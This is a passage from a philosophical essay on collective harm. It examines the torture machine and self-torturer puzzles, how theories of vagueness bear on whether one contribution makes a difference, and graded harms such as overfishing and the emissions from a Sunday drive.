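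In the comments on *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms*, one commenter and the blog's author discussed which of these senses matters morally. The commenter compared the torture machine to a pair of spot-the-difference pictures. Two viewers may have different experiences, but if neither can find the difference between the pictures, it is not clear that the difference matters. The blog's author replied by imagining someone whose introspection or working memory is so poor that even a large increase in pain would not alter his reports. He would still feel more pain, and it would be odd to discount this because he is bad at comparing. That seems right. We object to torture because of what it feels like, and a victim is not better off for having a worse memory. But the example stipulates that the pain has increased, so it cannot show that each switch, or any particular switch, increases it.

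How a level feels may also depend on what one compares it with. A patch of colour might look one way beside its left-hand neighbour and slightly different beside its right-hand one. Spiekermann takes this idea from Raffman's earlier work and uses it to explain how all the pairwise comparisons could be accurate. The relation would shift slightly along the series, so there would be no fixed relation for transitivity to apply to. This explanation applies less well to the torture machine. If all thousand people set their switches before the current comes on, the victim experiences only one level and has no neighbouring level to compare it with. The relevant facts are how that level would feel on its own and how the next one would have felt in its place.

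### Comparing neighbours with a third level

A victim who cannot tell two neighbouring levels apart directly may be able to do so by comparing each with a third. Kagan suggests that levels 66 and 67 might seem alike when the victim compares them directly, although 66 feels like level 0 and 67 does not. He says the same can happen with two complicated geometrical figures, which look alike until one compares each with a third. Gunnemyr calls this method triangulation, a name he takes from the philosopher Warren Quinn.

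Kagan uses triangulation to make his conclusion easier to accept, but Gunnemyr treats it as a separate argument, versions of which Norcross and others had given before Kagan. The victim cannot tell level 1 from level 0, but he can tell level 1,000 from level 0. So there must be a first level that he can tell from level 0, and the switch that brings him to that level makes a difference he can detect, if only indirectly. The argument relies on indistinguishability not being transitive, because it needs the comparison with level 0 to give different results at the two ends of the series.

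In the 50-switch model, the victim cannot tell levels 777 and 778 apart by comparing them directly. But he can tell level 778 from level 728, which is 50 switches lower, while he cannot tell level 777 from level 728. Every neighbouring pair can be distinguished in the same way, using a third level that is 50 switches from one and 49 from the other. So in the simplest model where "feels the same" fails to carry over, every switch makes a difference that the victim could discover.

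People probably can't distinguish levels this sharply, and Gunnemyr's objection starts from that point. Over a range of levels, it may be indeterminate whether the current feels different from level 0. If so, there are no two adjacent levels where the lower definitely feels like level 0 and the higher definitely does not. One might answer that there is still a first level that does not definitely feel like level 0. Gunnemyr replies that this may be indeterminate too, and that the same reply is available at every higher stage.

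Norcross and Erik Carlson tried to stop the regress by considering all its stages together. In their argument, it is "superindeterminate" whether a level feels different from level 0 if there is indeterminacy about this at any stage. They argued that there must then be a first superindeterminate level, because any indeterminacy about where it lies would already count as superindeterminacy. Carlson added that this argument might be faulty. Gunnemyr replies by imagining a victim with three buttons, marked "yes", "no" and "indeterminate". Asked whether the present level feels different from level 0, the victim presses "indeterminate". He presses it again when asked whether that is indeterminate, and at every later question. He never presses "yes", so he never confirms that there is indeterminacy at any stage.

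Gunnemyr's assumption that this victim is answering truthfully is doubtful. If "indeterminate" is the true answer to the first question, then the true answer to the second should be "yes". Perhaps a supporter of endless indeterminacy can explain why it is not, but the example includes no such explanation. The buttons also raise the problem of forced answers again. There is certainly a first level at which the victim does not press "no" in answer to the first question, and one can ask, as Nefsky did, whether anything in his experience changed there.

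Even if triangulation succeeds, finding one detectable switch early in the series does not show that this switch causes much harm. Gunnemyr suggests filling this gap by repeating the search. If the victim can first tell the difference from level 0 at level 67, then level 67 becomes the new baseline, and the next step is to find the first level he can tell from that. This continues until no detectable difference remains. Together, these differences should account for the victim's agony. Each must be considerable if there are few of them, and there must be many if each is barely noticeable, as the sum behind expected difference requires.

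### Quinn's self-torturer

Quinn's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (1990) describes a case in which one person takes all the steps. A man wears a device with 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000 (agony). He cannot feel the difference between any setting and the next. Once a week he may turn the dial up by one and receive $10,000, but he may never turn it down. At the start of each week he may also try out the other settings, after which the dial goes back to where it was.

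Each week, moving up a setting seems worth it, because he gets $10,000 and feels no worse. After a thousand weeks he has $10 million and is in so much pain that he would gladly give it all back to return to setting 0. Each move seemed to be an improvement, but together they led to an outcome he regards as far worse than his starting point.

This result depends both on indistinguishability not being transitive and on the assumption that a setting is more painful than its neighbour only if he can tell the two apart. The no-difference argument relies on the same assumption about the torture machine's victim. Given that assumption, setting 1 with its money is better than setting 0, setting 2 is better than setting 1, and so on up to setting 1,000, but setting 1,000 is worse than setting 0, so "better than" is circular.

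Act consequentialism cannot guide choices with a circular ranking like this. Suppose someone offered the man all 1,001 settings at once, each with its accumulated money. Whichever he chose, another would have been better, so act consequentialism would count every choice as wrong. Someone who defends the possibility of a torture machine without a trigger in this way avoids one problem for consequentialism, the need to find a switch that matters, only by accepting a ranking on which he has no right choice.

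The natural alternative is to give up the assumption. If the man would pay more than $10 million to escape the final pain, and if each setting has a definite degree of badness, then the average step adds pain that he would pay more than $10,000 to avoid, which is more than the step earns him. Some of the early steps may still be worth taking. His mistake is to compare each setting only with the one next to it, when he can also use the weekly trials to compare it with setting 0.

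Alex Voorhoeve and Ken Binmore recommended something like this in 2006. As Spiekermann describes their proposal, the man should compare settings that are far apart, try them many times, and correct his judgement that neighbouring settings are equally painful. Quinn himself thought the man should instead choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and stop there, even though the next step would look attractive.

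Spiekermann accepts that a person whose own choices lead him to disaster has reason to correct his preferences. He is less sure that this applies to the torture machine, where many people cause the harm and the victim has made no choices to correct. This difference counts more against Quinn's solution than against correcting the preferences. A thousand strangers with one switch each may have no common plan to stop at level 300. But any of them who is a consequentialist still has to rank the outcomes, and a circular ranking is no more useful to him than to the self-torturer.

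Gunnemyr mentions a way to avoid both the circle and the trigger. Some philosophers think that two things can be "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they are not exactly equal. In his example from Britpop, Oasis might be on a par with Blur, and Blur on a par with Pulp, although Pulp are better than Oasis. If neighbouring pains were on a par, no single switch would make things worse, although all of them together would. The circle would not follow either, because adding a small bonus to one of two options that are on a par need not make it better than the other. But parity is most plausible when things differ in several respects that are hard to weigh against each other, such as the songs and lyrics of two bands. Neighbouring levels of the torture machine differ only in the strength of one current, so it is hard to see what there would be to weigh.

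### How much of the reductio survives

Some readers may not want to call a difference perceivable when the victim cannot detect it by direct comparison. Kagan says they can instead call it an imperceptible difference in how the victim feels, a description he again owes to Hare. He argues that this is enough for the consequentialist, because the troubling idea was that an act could make someone's pain worse without changing how that person feels at all.

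The fallback brings Kagan close to Parfit's view that pain can increase imperceptibly, which Kagan had at first doubted. It also lets his argument survive the objections to the victim's answers, because the victim need not report or notice any difference between neighbouring levels. If each level of the machine feels a definite way to the victim, at least one switch must change how he feels, because level 0 and level 1,000 feel different. The same reasoning applies to other experiences, including Kagan's example of pollution that slowly turns a blue sky grey, but not to harms that nobody feels.

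This rules out a machine on which every two neighbouring levels feel exactly alike but the first and last feel different, though it leaves open a machine on which it is indeterminate, at some or all of the steps, whether the feeling has changed. Kagan's argument requires each level to have a definite feeling, and the victim's reports cannot establish that it does.

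## What theories of vagueness imply for a single contribution

Kagan's argument does not cover a machine with some levels at which the amount of harm to the victim is indefinite. Whether one more switch could make things worse at such a level depends on what vagueness is. The leading theories of vagueness, proposed mostly to solve the paradox of the heap, imply that a sorites series has a cutoff of some kind. They differ on whether the cutoff is a fact that nobody can discover, a by-product of how we use words, or something unsettled in the world.

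### A harm with a vague cutoff

An example invented for this report makes the theories easier to compare. A thousand people each control one switch. The victim is clearly unharmed if 100 or fewer switches are on, and clearly suffers 1,000 units of harm if 200 or more are on. The harm arrives all at once, at some switch from the 101st to the 200th, but it is vague which. Pain probably doesn't work this way, but the all-or-nothing pattern makes the effects of vagueness easy to see.

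A sharpening is one acceptable way of making a vague term fully precise. The word "harmed" has 100 sharpenings here, one for each place where the cutoff could go. On any one of them, a person's switch makes a difference only if the number of other people who flip is exactly one less than the cutoff. If c is the cutoff and P(c − 1) is the probability that exactly c − 1 others flip, the expected difference on that sharpening is

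P(c − 1) × 1,000.

Suppose that every number of others from 0 to 999 is equally likely. Then P(c − 1) is 1/1,000 wherever the cutoff goes, and the expected difference is 1 unit on all 100 sharpenings. It is therefore determinate that the expected difference is 1 unit, although it is indeterminate which switch does the harm. (To call something indeterminate is to say that it has no settled answer, as opposed to an answer nobody knows.)

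Every level has a definite harm on each sharpening, so the middle terms of the expected-difference formula still cancel. Only the harm at the two ends of the series needs to be the same on every sharpening.

The result changes if the person knows how many others will flip their switches. If she knows that exactly 150 will, her switch adds 1,000 units on the sharpening with its cutoff at 151 and nothing on the other 99 sharpenings. If exactly 700 will, it adds nothing on any sharpening.

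The sharpenings can agree even if she knows something about the number. If she knows only that it is between 100 and 199, with each number equally likely, the expected difference is 10 units on every sharpening. But if she can narrow it down to between 150 and 199, the expected difference is 20 units on half the sharpenings and zero on the other half.

### What kind of fact the cutoff is

Epistemicists believe that vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can locate. On their view, one particular switch does the harm, perhaps the 137th, and the cutoff is vague only in the sense that we don't know where it is. Timothy Williamson, the best-known epistemicist, holds that a word's boundary depends on how the whole community uses the word, in a way too complicated for anyone to work out. If people had used the word slightly differently, the boundary would have been elsewhere, so a person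 who guessed 137 would be right only by luck.

An epistemicist can treat the cutoff like any other unknown fact. If she knows that 150 others will flip their switches and considers the 100 possible cutoffs equally likely, her switch has a 1 in 100 chance of adding 1,000 units, so the expected difference is 10 units.

In *Indeterminate Oughts*, the philosopher Robert Williams holds that people should take account of their uncertainty about the facts in deciding what to do, but ignore their uncertainty about what is valuable. If not knowing where harm begins is uncertainty about value, the person can't average over the possible cutoffs, so the expected difference is either 1,000 or zero, and she cannot tell which. Williams is inclined to count not knowing where harm begins as uncertainty about the facts, though he knows of no compelling argument either way.

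He has a more serious objection to Williamson's version of epistemicism. A distant community might use "permissible" much as we do, to guide action and to assign praise and blame, but apply it according to Kant's principles while we apply it according to consequences. Visitors from our community would think the locals were wrong about what is permissible, not that they were talking about something else. So the reference of "permissible" seems to stay the same when usage changes, whereas Williamson explains vagueness by saying reference shifts with usage. The same difficulty seems to arise for "harmed", since it would be strange if a slight difference in how people elsewhere used the word changed which switch harmed the victim.

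Other philosophers think there is no unknown cutoff between harmless and harmful levels. Three-valued logic adds a third value, "indefinite", to true and false. In the example, the sentence "the victim is harmed" is false up to level 100, indefinite from 101 to 199, and true from 200 on. So the series has two sharp lines, at the 101st and 200th switches.

Calculating an expected difference then requires deciding how much harm to count at the indefinite levels. Williams illustrates this choice with a bower bird that values blue things. The bird might value an outcome by the number of blue things in it, or by the number of things of which it is *true* that they are blue. In ordinary logic these numbers are the same, but they can differ if "this is blue" is neither true nor false of a borderline object. If harm counts only once it is true that the victim is harmed, the 200th switch adds all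 1,000 units. A person who knows that 150 others will flip their switches then adds no harm by flipping hers, because she only moves the victim from one indefinite level to another.

Supervaluationists count a sentence as true if it is true on every sharpening, false if it is false on every sharpening, and neither otherwise. "The victim is harmed at level 150" is neither, because the sharpenings disagree. But "some switch takes the victim from unharmed to harmed" is true, because it is true on every sharpening, even though it is not true of any particular switch. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, supervaluationists must therefore accept that "there is a cutoff" can be true when "the cutoff is here" is not true of any place.

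On this view No Threshold is false, because on every sharpening some step is worse than the one before it. So a person at the machine cannot truthfully say that her switch would leave the victim no worse off however many others flipped theirs. Her critics, however, cannot truthfully name a specific number of flipped switches at which adding hers would make him worse off.

Supervaluationism can also explain why No Threshold is so tempting. On Williams's account in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy* (2014), the chance that someone will deny a claim matches the proportion of sharpenings on which it is false. The claim that the 151st switch does the harm is false on 99 of the 100 sharpenings, and so is the same claim about any other switch in the range. People will therefore deny almost every such claim when they consider it alone. But the denials cannot all be true, because on each sharpening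 one of them is false.

Degree theorists think sentences can be more or less true, so they replace the sharp change with a gradual one. For example, "the victim is harmed" might be true to degree 0 at level 100, 0.5 at level 150, and 1 at level 200, with each switch between levels 100 and 200 adding 0.01. If the amount of harm is proportional to the degree of truth, as in another of the rules Williams considers for the bower bird, each of those 100 switches definitely adds 10 units. For an epistemicist, each switch has a 1 in 100 chance of adding 1,000 units, so its expected harm is also 10 units.

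The figure depends on degrees of truth, which are hard to justify. It isn't clear what it means for a sentence to be 0.37 true, or why its degree should be 0.37 and not 0.38. A sharp line also remains at the first level where the sentence is completely true.

Finally, some philosophers think that the world itself can be unsettled, not just our words for it. Elizabeth Barnes and Williams describe this as a situation in which there are several complete and precise ways for reality to be, and nothing settles which is actual. In each of these, some particular switch harms the victim. As in supervaluationism, it is therefore determinate that some switch harms him, but on this view what happens to him is unsettled, not just whether "harmed" applies to him.

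In *Causal and Moral Indeterminacy*, Bernstein applies this idea to responsibility for harm. In one example, Jane has one bullet left and sees four enemy soldiers about to kill four of her fellow soldiers. She could save any one of her fellow soldiers, but she cannot choose which, and all four die. Bernstein argues that Jane determinately caused one death, though it is indeterminate whose. In a second version, Jane could instead have saved two soldiers by shooting a propane truck, so even the number of deaths she caused is indeterminate.

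The torture machine gives a similar contrast. If a person knows only that between 100 and 199 others will flip their switches, the expected difference from that person's flip is a definite 10 units, even though it is indeterminate which switch does the harm. If the person knows that exactly 150 others will flip, their own flip adds either 1,000 units or nothing, and it is indeterminate which.

She cannot work out what to do from indeterminacy in the world alone. Barnes and Ross Cameron think people can have ordinary uncertainty about unsettled matters, such as whether floods will stop the trains tomorrow. If so, she can again arrive at 10 units. Williams thinks this is a more promising way to treat indeterminacy like ignorance than Williamson's epistemicism, because it does not require the meaning of moral words to shift with usage.

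The table gives the expected difference in units of harm. The column for three-valued logic counts harm only where it is true that the victim is harmed.

| Number of others who flip | Supervaluationism | Epistemicism, with belief spread evenly | Degree theory | Three-valued logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 999, equally likely | 1 on every sharpening | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 to 199, equally likely | 10 on every sharpening | 10 | 10 | 10 |
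| 150 to 199, equally likely | 20 on half, 0 on half | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Exactly 150 | 1,000 on one, 0 on 99 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Exactly 700 | 0 on every sharpening | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The theories agree in the first two rows and the last. They disagree only when the person knows enough to estimate the total, and that estimate falls partly or wholly inside the vague range. Drivers and shoppers seldom know that much about what others are doing.

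### A cutoff that nobody need feel

In *Making a vague difference*, Gunnemyr argues that epistemicism, three-valued logic and supervaluationism all imply that every collective harm case has a threshold, which seems to support Kagan. On each theory, it is false that flipping one more switch never takes the victim from "not in pain" to "in pain".

Gunnemyr also argues by elimination that some switch makes "the victim is in pain" true, because the other ways out of the sorites argument about pain are worse. One could deny that the victim is free of pain at level 0 or that he is in pain at level 1,000. Peter Unger denied that heaps or extreme pains exist, but few people will agree with him. One could also say, as Bertrand Russell did, that arguments containing vague words are neither valid nor invalid. But this argument uses only two elementary rules, applying a general claim to a particular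 case and drawing the consequence of an "if" statement, and we would lose a great deal by giving them up.

The problem for Kagan is that this cutoff is in the meaning of "pain", and the victim need not feel anything change when he crosses it. On Williamson's account, natural divisions help fix the boundaries of some words. If people mistook fool's gold for gold slightly more often, "gold" would still refer to gold, because the two substances are different. Pain that grows by tiny steps has no such division, so the boundary of "in pain" depends entirely on how people use the phrase. A victim who hedges, as Kagan expects him to, might grow steadily more confident that he is in pain without ever noticing a difference between one level and the next.

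Supervaluationism is no more helpful. Bertil Rolf objected that it makes "there is a sharp boundary between red and pink" true, although no such boundary exists. Supervaluationists such as Rosanna Keefe accept this result, but if they are right, we cannot infer anything about what the victim perceives from the truth of a sentence about a boundary. John Broome avoids the result by restricting the sentences to which the theory applies, so in his version the theory does not imply that sentence.

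Gunnemyr assumes, with Kagan, that only perceptible differences in harm matter morally, so the switch that makes "the victim is in pain" true may do no harm that matters. Kagan's argument needs a switch that changes what the victim feels, and none of the three theories guarantees that one exists. Gunnemyr concludes that we should treat cases without a perceptible threshold as possible until somebody finds a better argument that they are impossible.

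A defender of Kagan could apply the theories to a different phrase, such as "feels different from level 0". This phrase is also vague, and it clearly does not apply at the bottom of the series and clearly applies at the top, so by the same reasoning it has a cutoff. But Gunnemyr can reply that this cutoff, too, may lie only in the meaning of the phrase. The reply works for any description of the victim's experience, so a theory about vague language could never establish the cutoff in the experience itself that Kagan needs.

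The invented example avoids this gap only because it stipulates that 1,000 units of harm depend on the vague cutoff. If the harm consists entirely in what the victim feels, someone must still argue that his suffering, and not just the word "pain", is vague in this way. If the indeterminacy were in the world, the cutoff would concern more than words. Gunnemyr sets aside the theory of indeterminacy in the world because Kagan claims that cases without a trigger are conceptually impossible.

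### Acting when the sharpenings disagree

Suppose the person who knows that 150 others will flip would get half a unit of pleasure from flipping her own switch. Flipping is better by half a unit on 99 sharpenings and worse by 999.5 units on the remaining one. An epistemicist or a degree theorist would compare the half unit of pleasure with 10 units of harm and not flip. A supervaluationist has no obvious way to combine the verdicts, because the sharpenings are not possibilities with probabilities attached.

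Williams approaches this problem through a case about survival. Alpha is about to enter a machine called the Cabinet, and a person called Omega will come out. It will be indeterminate whether Omega is Alpha. A broker offers to take $100 from Alpha now and give Omega thousands of dollars later. Alpha cares only about himself. Williams assigns these values to the outcomes:

| | Omega is Alpha | Omega is not Alpha |
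|---|---|---|
| Invest | +100 | −100 |
| Refuse | +10 | −90 |

If Alpha had a 50 per cent chance of surviving, investing would have an expected value of 0 and refusing an expected value of −40, so he should invest. But he already knows all the relevant facts, and they do not settle whether he survives.

Williams considers a rule called Caprice, on which an act is permissible if it is best on at least one sharpening, so Alpha may either invest or refuse. Under a second rule, Randomize, he chooses at random, giving each act a probability that matches the proportion of sharpenings on which it is best. Williams develops these rules to show how inconstant behaviour could be rational, but doesn't claim to have proved that it is. He is also wary of extending the approach from personal identity to every kind of indeterminacy.

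In the torture machine case, Caprice would permit the person to flip her switch for half a unit of pleasure. Randomize would have her flip it 99 times in 100, even if the possible harm were a million units instead of a thousand. A rule that counts sharpenings without considering how much is at stake on each seems badly suited to cases where a small benefit must be weighed against a great harm.

A supporter of Williams could answer that an average can be wrong on every sharpening. Williams's *Classicism and Indeterminacy* describes a colour patch hidden in a bag, equally likely to be clearly red or on the border of red. On sharpenings that count the borderline shade as red, one should be certain that the patch is red. On the others, one should be 50 per cent confident. A compromise of 75 per cent is wrong on all of them. Similarly, for someone who knows that 150 others will flip, each sharpening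 gives a difference of either 1,000 units or zero, so an expected difference of 10 units is wrong on every sharpening. The average describes the switch's effect poorly, but it might still be a sensible measure of how careful to be.

Choosing at random also causes problems when one choice follows another. Suppose Alpha invests, and the broker then offers to cancel the deal and return half his money. If Alpha chooses at random each time, he may invest, then cancel, and end up $50 poorer. Williams therefore lets earlier choices restrict later ones. Once Alpha acts in a way that is wrong on some sharpening, he must ignore that sharpening in future.

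This restriction works well for one person who controls all thousand switches and gets half a unit of pleasure from each, because she always stops before the victim is clearly harmed. She can safely turn on the first 100. At the 101st, one sharpening in 100 counts against going on, so she turns it on with probability 99/100. If she does, she discards that sharpening, and her probability of continuing at the next switch is 98/99. The probability keeps falling, and if she reaches the 200th switch, the only remaining sharpening has its cutoff there, so she must stop.

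Consistency can keep one person from drifting into clear harm, but it does not restrain a thousand people who choose separately. Suppose they come to the machine one at a time, and each can see how many switches are already on. Each faces the full set of sharpenings, because nobody has to be consistent with a stranger's choice. In the vague range, about one person in 100 leaves the switch off, and the next person then faces the same choice. Moving the machine from level 100 to level 200 therefore takes only about 101 people on average.

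Adam Elga, who also criticised the no-difference argument, found a further problem. Suppose the broker offers Alpha a few extra dollars to wait five minutes before deciding. Alpha knows that he will then choose at random, so he must value waiting as an even mixture of investing and refusing. If the extra dollars are worth one unit, waiting is worth +56 if Omega is Alpha and −94 if not. Investing now is better in the first case and refusing now is better in the second, so the theory seems to forbid Alpha to take what looks like free money.

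One of Williams's replies is that acting under indeterminacy involves making up one's mind. When Alpha invests, he judges without grounds that Omega is Alpha, and he stands by that judgement afterwards. If he assumes that he will act rationally after the delay, on each sharpening he expects to make the choice that is best on that sharpening, and waiting becomes the best option. This solves the problem, but it requires Alpha to be certain on each sharpening about what he will do, even though he knows the chance is 50 per cent. Williams finds the proposal attractive but admits that it is much more controversial than the rest of his account.

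### When nothing favours the act

In the blog post *Vagueness and Making a Difference*, the philosopher Theron Pummer proposes that if it is indeterminate whether flipping a switch makes the world worse, that indeterminacy is itself a reason against flipping it. Pummer supports this with a self-interested choice between two processes. The first will leave you exactly as well off as you are now. After the second, it will be indeterminate whether you are just as well off or will suffer horribly for decades and then die. You seem to have a reason to avoid the second process, and Pummer says this isn't because you are treating indeterminacy as a kind of risk.

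Pummer also takes seriously the weaker view that if it is indeterminate whether an act makes the world worse, it is only indeterminate whether there is a reason against it. Even so, an indeterminate reason can settle a choice when nothing favours the act. If there is no reason to flip the switch, and it is indeterminate whether there is a reason not to, then one should leave it alone, because doing so loses nothing on any sharpening.

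This seems right, but it settles few real cases. People usually drive, fly or buy chicken because they gain something by it. When 150 others will flip the switch, even half a unit of pleasure makes flipping it better on 99 of the 100 sharpenings, so something now favours the act. Pummer says it is more difficult to decide what to do when other things are not equal, and leaves that question open.

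The stronger view can apply to such cases only if we know how much an indeterminate harm counts, and Pummer does not give it a weight. The invented example suggests a limit of 10 units per switch on average. If the 100 switches in the vague range averaged more than that, the reasons against flipping them would add up to more than the harm they do together.

In the comments on the post, Richard Yetter Chappell objects to Pummer's description of the torture machine, in which neighbouring settings feel exactly the same. Like Graff Fara, Chappell argues from the logic of identity that the first and last settings would then feel the same too. Pummer is sympathetic to this objection and says his proposal is meant for cases of vague harm, if there are any. This restriction matters because the proposal works only if it is *indeterminate* whether a step makes things worse. If it were determinate that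 no step did, there would be no indeterminate harm to count against anyone.

Williams reaches a similar result in his later work on moral choices. He holds that a choice is permissible, from the point of view of the person deciding, if it is not determinately wrong. His reason is that critics cannot condemn such a choice without taking a side on the unsettled question. This seems to permit too much. Suppose you promised the bower bird something blue, and you can bring either a blue spoon or a greenish-blue fork. Bringing the fork is not determinately wrong, but surely you should bring the spoon.

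Williams agrees. A person who brings the fork has to decide arbitrarily that it is blue. Even if she is right, she has reached that judgement unreliably, and a good person avoids doing that when a clearly permissible option is available. Someone at the torture machine who gains nothing from flipping has such an option. If the right act is the one with the best results, someone who gains half a unit and knows that 150 others will flip does not, because flipping is right on 99 sharpenings. She has to make an arbitrary judgement either way, and Williams thinks she should be uneasy about it.

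### Vagueness about where the vagueness begins

The invented example has a vague cutoff, but the vague range has sharp edges. The 100th switch is clearly harmless and the 101st is a borderline case. Ordinary vagueness rarely has such edges. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* gives the example of twilight, which lies on the border between day and night. Besides being unclear when night begins, it is unclear when twilight begins. Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness.

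A standard objection to three-valued logic is that it still draws sharp lines. Someone who finds it incredible that one switch takes the victim from unharmed to harmed should find it no easier to believe that one switch takes him from unharmed to borderline. Adding a fourth or fifth value only adds more lines. Supervaluationists face a related problem, because it may be vague which ways of making "harmed" precise are acceptable. Epistemicists can say that the range of borderline cases also has sharp, unknown edges, though this gives them more hidden boundaries to explain.

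Crispin Wright regards higher-order vagueness as an illusion, and Diana Raffman points out that people do not talk about borderline cases of borderline cases. Its defenders reply that people avoid repeating "borderline" because the result is confusing, just as they avoid repeating "million", but that both repetitions make sense.

If higher-order vagueness is real, it affects some of the results much more than others. When every number of others from 0 to 999 is equally likely, the expected difference is 1 unit wherever the cutoff lies from the 1st switch to the 1,000th, so blurring the edges of the vague range does not change it. But the epistemicist's figure of 10 units for someone who knows that 150 others will flip depends on there being exactly 100 possible cutoffs. If the range ran from 91 to 210, there would be 120 possible cutoffs, and the figure would drop to about 8.3.

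A more radical critic might say that any way of making "harmed" more precise leaves some vagueness, so the word has no fully precise sharpenings on which to do the calculation. Supervaluationists can answer that a sharpening only has to draw a line that fits all the clear cases, even if it does not capture the word's real meaning. The critic may still doubt that a statement containing a vague word is true just when it is true on all such sharpenings, but would then need another explanation of how a thousand steps lead from no harm to 1,000 units.

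A person at the machine can often act sensibly without settling any of this. Suppose she isn't sure how many others will flip their switches, but gives a probability of at least 1 in 2,000 to each number at which her switch might be the one that does the harm. The expected harm from flipping her switch is then at least half a unit on every sharpening that anyone might accept. If flipping it would bring her only a tenth of a unit of pleasure, she should leave it off, even though nobody can say where the harm begins or where it becomes unclear whether there is harm.

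## Vague words and graded harms

The theories of vagueness describe what follows if a harm depends on a vague boundary. Richard Yetter Chappell thinks harms seldom do, and that people mistake vagueness in their words for vagueness in the harm. In *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms*, he argues that the world is precise in all fundamental respects, and that vagueness enters only through high-level descriptions such as "heap" and "bald". He concludes that the things that fundamentally matter are not vague, because morality concerns the world rather than our descriptions of it.

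On this view, a harm that looks vague is usually a graded harm, which grows by small but real amounts as the underlying magnitude changes. If a man loses his savings a penny at a time, nobody can say which penny made him poor. But each loss leaves him with less money, and "poor" is only a rough word for how little he has.

### The fish in the lake

Kagan counts the fishing village as a triggering case, but Nefsky suggests there may be no sharp point at which the fish can no longer replenish themselves.

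Chappell agrees that "a healthy ability to replenish" is vague, but thinks what matters is what happens to the fish, and no fish has an indeterminate number of offspring. Where it is unclear whether the phrase applies, each fish taken, or every few, makes the stock slightly worse at replenishing itself. If the stock will either recover completely or collapse, taking an extra fish may instead reduce the chance of recovery.

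A referee told Chappell that there could be no definite number of fish at which a population fails to recover, because recovery also depends on luck. In *Five Fallacies of Collective Harm* (2021), Chappell replies that luck is not indeterminacy. Given the weather and everything else that happens in a particular year, some number of fish makes the difference, even if nobody could ever find out which.

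A simple model shows how definite the facts can be when the phrase is vague. The theory of fisheries in FAO's *Section 1. (Surplus) production, productivity, trophic level and density dependence*, a guide from the United Nations' food agency, makes a stock's regrowth a dome-shaped function of its size, with the peak at some intermediate level. Suppose a lake can hold 10,000 fish, and a stock of B fish grows each year by

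0.5 × B × (1 − B/10,000).

Regrowth peaks at 1,250 fish a year, when the stock is 5,000. If there are 2,000 fish in the lake, taking one more leaves about 1.3 fewer a year later. If there are 8,000, taking one more leaves only about 0.7 fewer, because a less crowded stock regrows faster. The size of the loss depends on how many fish are in the lake, but the stock ends up smaller in both cases.

Now suppose the lake starts with 5,000 fish and the village takes a fixed number every year. If it takes 1,250, the stock stays at 5,000 forever. If it takes 1,251, the fish last more than two centuries, and if it takes 1,300, they last about 30 years. The model therefore has a sharp line between sustainable and unsustainable catches, as Kagan supposed. Beyond that line the harm is graded, because each extra fish in the yearly catch brings the collapse nearer.

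Nefsky has a better reply than insisting that the fish's ability to breed is vague. In *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, Nefsky points out that a small change in something that causes harm need not change the harm. One more act might raise the sea by a trillionth of a metre without making its effects any worse. Similarly, a lake with 4,999 fish might feed the village just as well as a lake with 5,000. To show that the harm is graded, Chappell has to show that losing a fish makes the villagers worse off, not just that it leaves fewer fish in the lake.

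That seems possible here. As the stock shrinks, some family will eventually bring home one fish fewer than it otherwise would have, which is a definite loss. It may be vague how much worse off a slightly hungrier family is, but that vagueness is about hunger, which is more like pain than like a number of fish.

### A test for vague harm

The dispute about the lake involves three possible structures:

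- **A sharp step:** the harm jumps at an exact number of acts, as when one vote changes who wins.
- **A graded harm:** each act, or every few acts, adds a small real amount.
- **Indeterminate badness:** many acts clearly make things worse, but at some steps it is indeterminate whether one more act does.

Sharp steps and graded harms both give triggering cases, so only indeterminate badness could give a nontriggering one.

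One can test whether a harm's badness is indeterminate by imagining that every fact about the underlying magnitude and its effects is fixed, then asking whether it is still open how bad things are. If the only open question is which word to use, the harm itself isn't vague, and the pattern of effects will show whether it has steps or is graded.

The test is meant to identify indeterminate questions rather than questions whose answers nobody knows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes indeterminate questions as incomplete in themselves, so that no amount of investigation could settle them. Epistemicists believe that questions involving vague words have hidden answers, so they will say that the test never identifies an indeterminate question.

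Once we know the size of the fish stock in every year and what each family catches, the only thing left to decide is whether to call the stock "able to replenish itself".

The worn lawn is less straightforward. If the harm is dead grass or the cost of reseeding, no important question remains open. But the harm in Gunnemyr's example is the lawn's lost beauty, which may depend on how the lawn looks to people. A commenter on Chappell's post made a similar point about baldness, saying that people care whether others find them less handsome, not how many hairs others see. Chappell replied that other people's judgements also come in degrees, and that where a single step is too small to notice, an occasional step triggers a change in judgement. This is plausible if the lawn's beauty matters because visitors enjoy it. But if beauty matters apart from anyone's enjoyment, someone could know the position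 of every blade of grass and still wonder whether the last crossing made the lawn less beautiful.

Nefsky's example about fairness is stronger than the lake example. Two poor communities have an equal claim to a large supply of clean water, and a committee divides it between them. Nefsky thinks that giving one community a few more drops would not make the division any less fair. The commenter agreed, arguing that only rough equality matters, and Chappell conceded that this case is more compelling. Chappell suggested that every drop away from perfect equality might make the division very slightly less fair, or that there might be a sharp line nobody can find. Neither suggestion is absurd, but the first implies that exact equality is valuable, and few people would care about that. In this case, there does seem to be a question about how bad the outcome is even after we know where every drop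 went.

Kagan also imagines factories whose smoke darkens the sky without poisoning anyone, where no person ever has more than one particle from any one factory in view. The amount of light that gets through varies by degree, even though "grey" is vague. For an astronomer who needs the light, that amount determines how bad the smoke is. But for everyone else, the smoke is harmful because a gloomy sky is less pleasant to look at, so we have to apply the test to their experience, as we do with pain.

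### One Sunday drive

The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argued in *It's Not My Fault* (2005) that no defensible moral principle obliges individuals to reduce their greenhouse gas emissions. Barnett's *No Free Lunch* quotes his passage about a Sunday drive. Sinnott-Armstrong doubts that the drive warms the planet at all. Even if it does, he says, the drive harms no one, because warming harms people only through events such as storms, floods, droughts and heatwaves, and nobody can trace any of these to the drive.

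Nobody can trace a flood to a single car trip, or the butcher's next order to a particular shopper, but this doesn't show that the trip or the purchase makes no difference.

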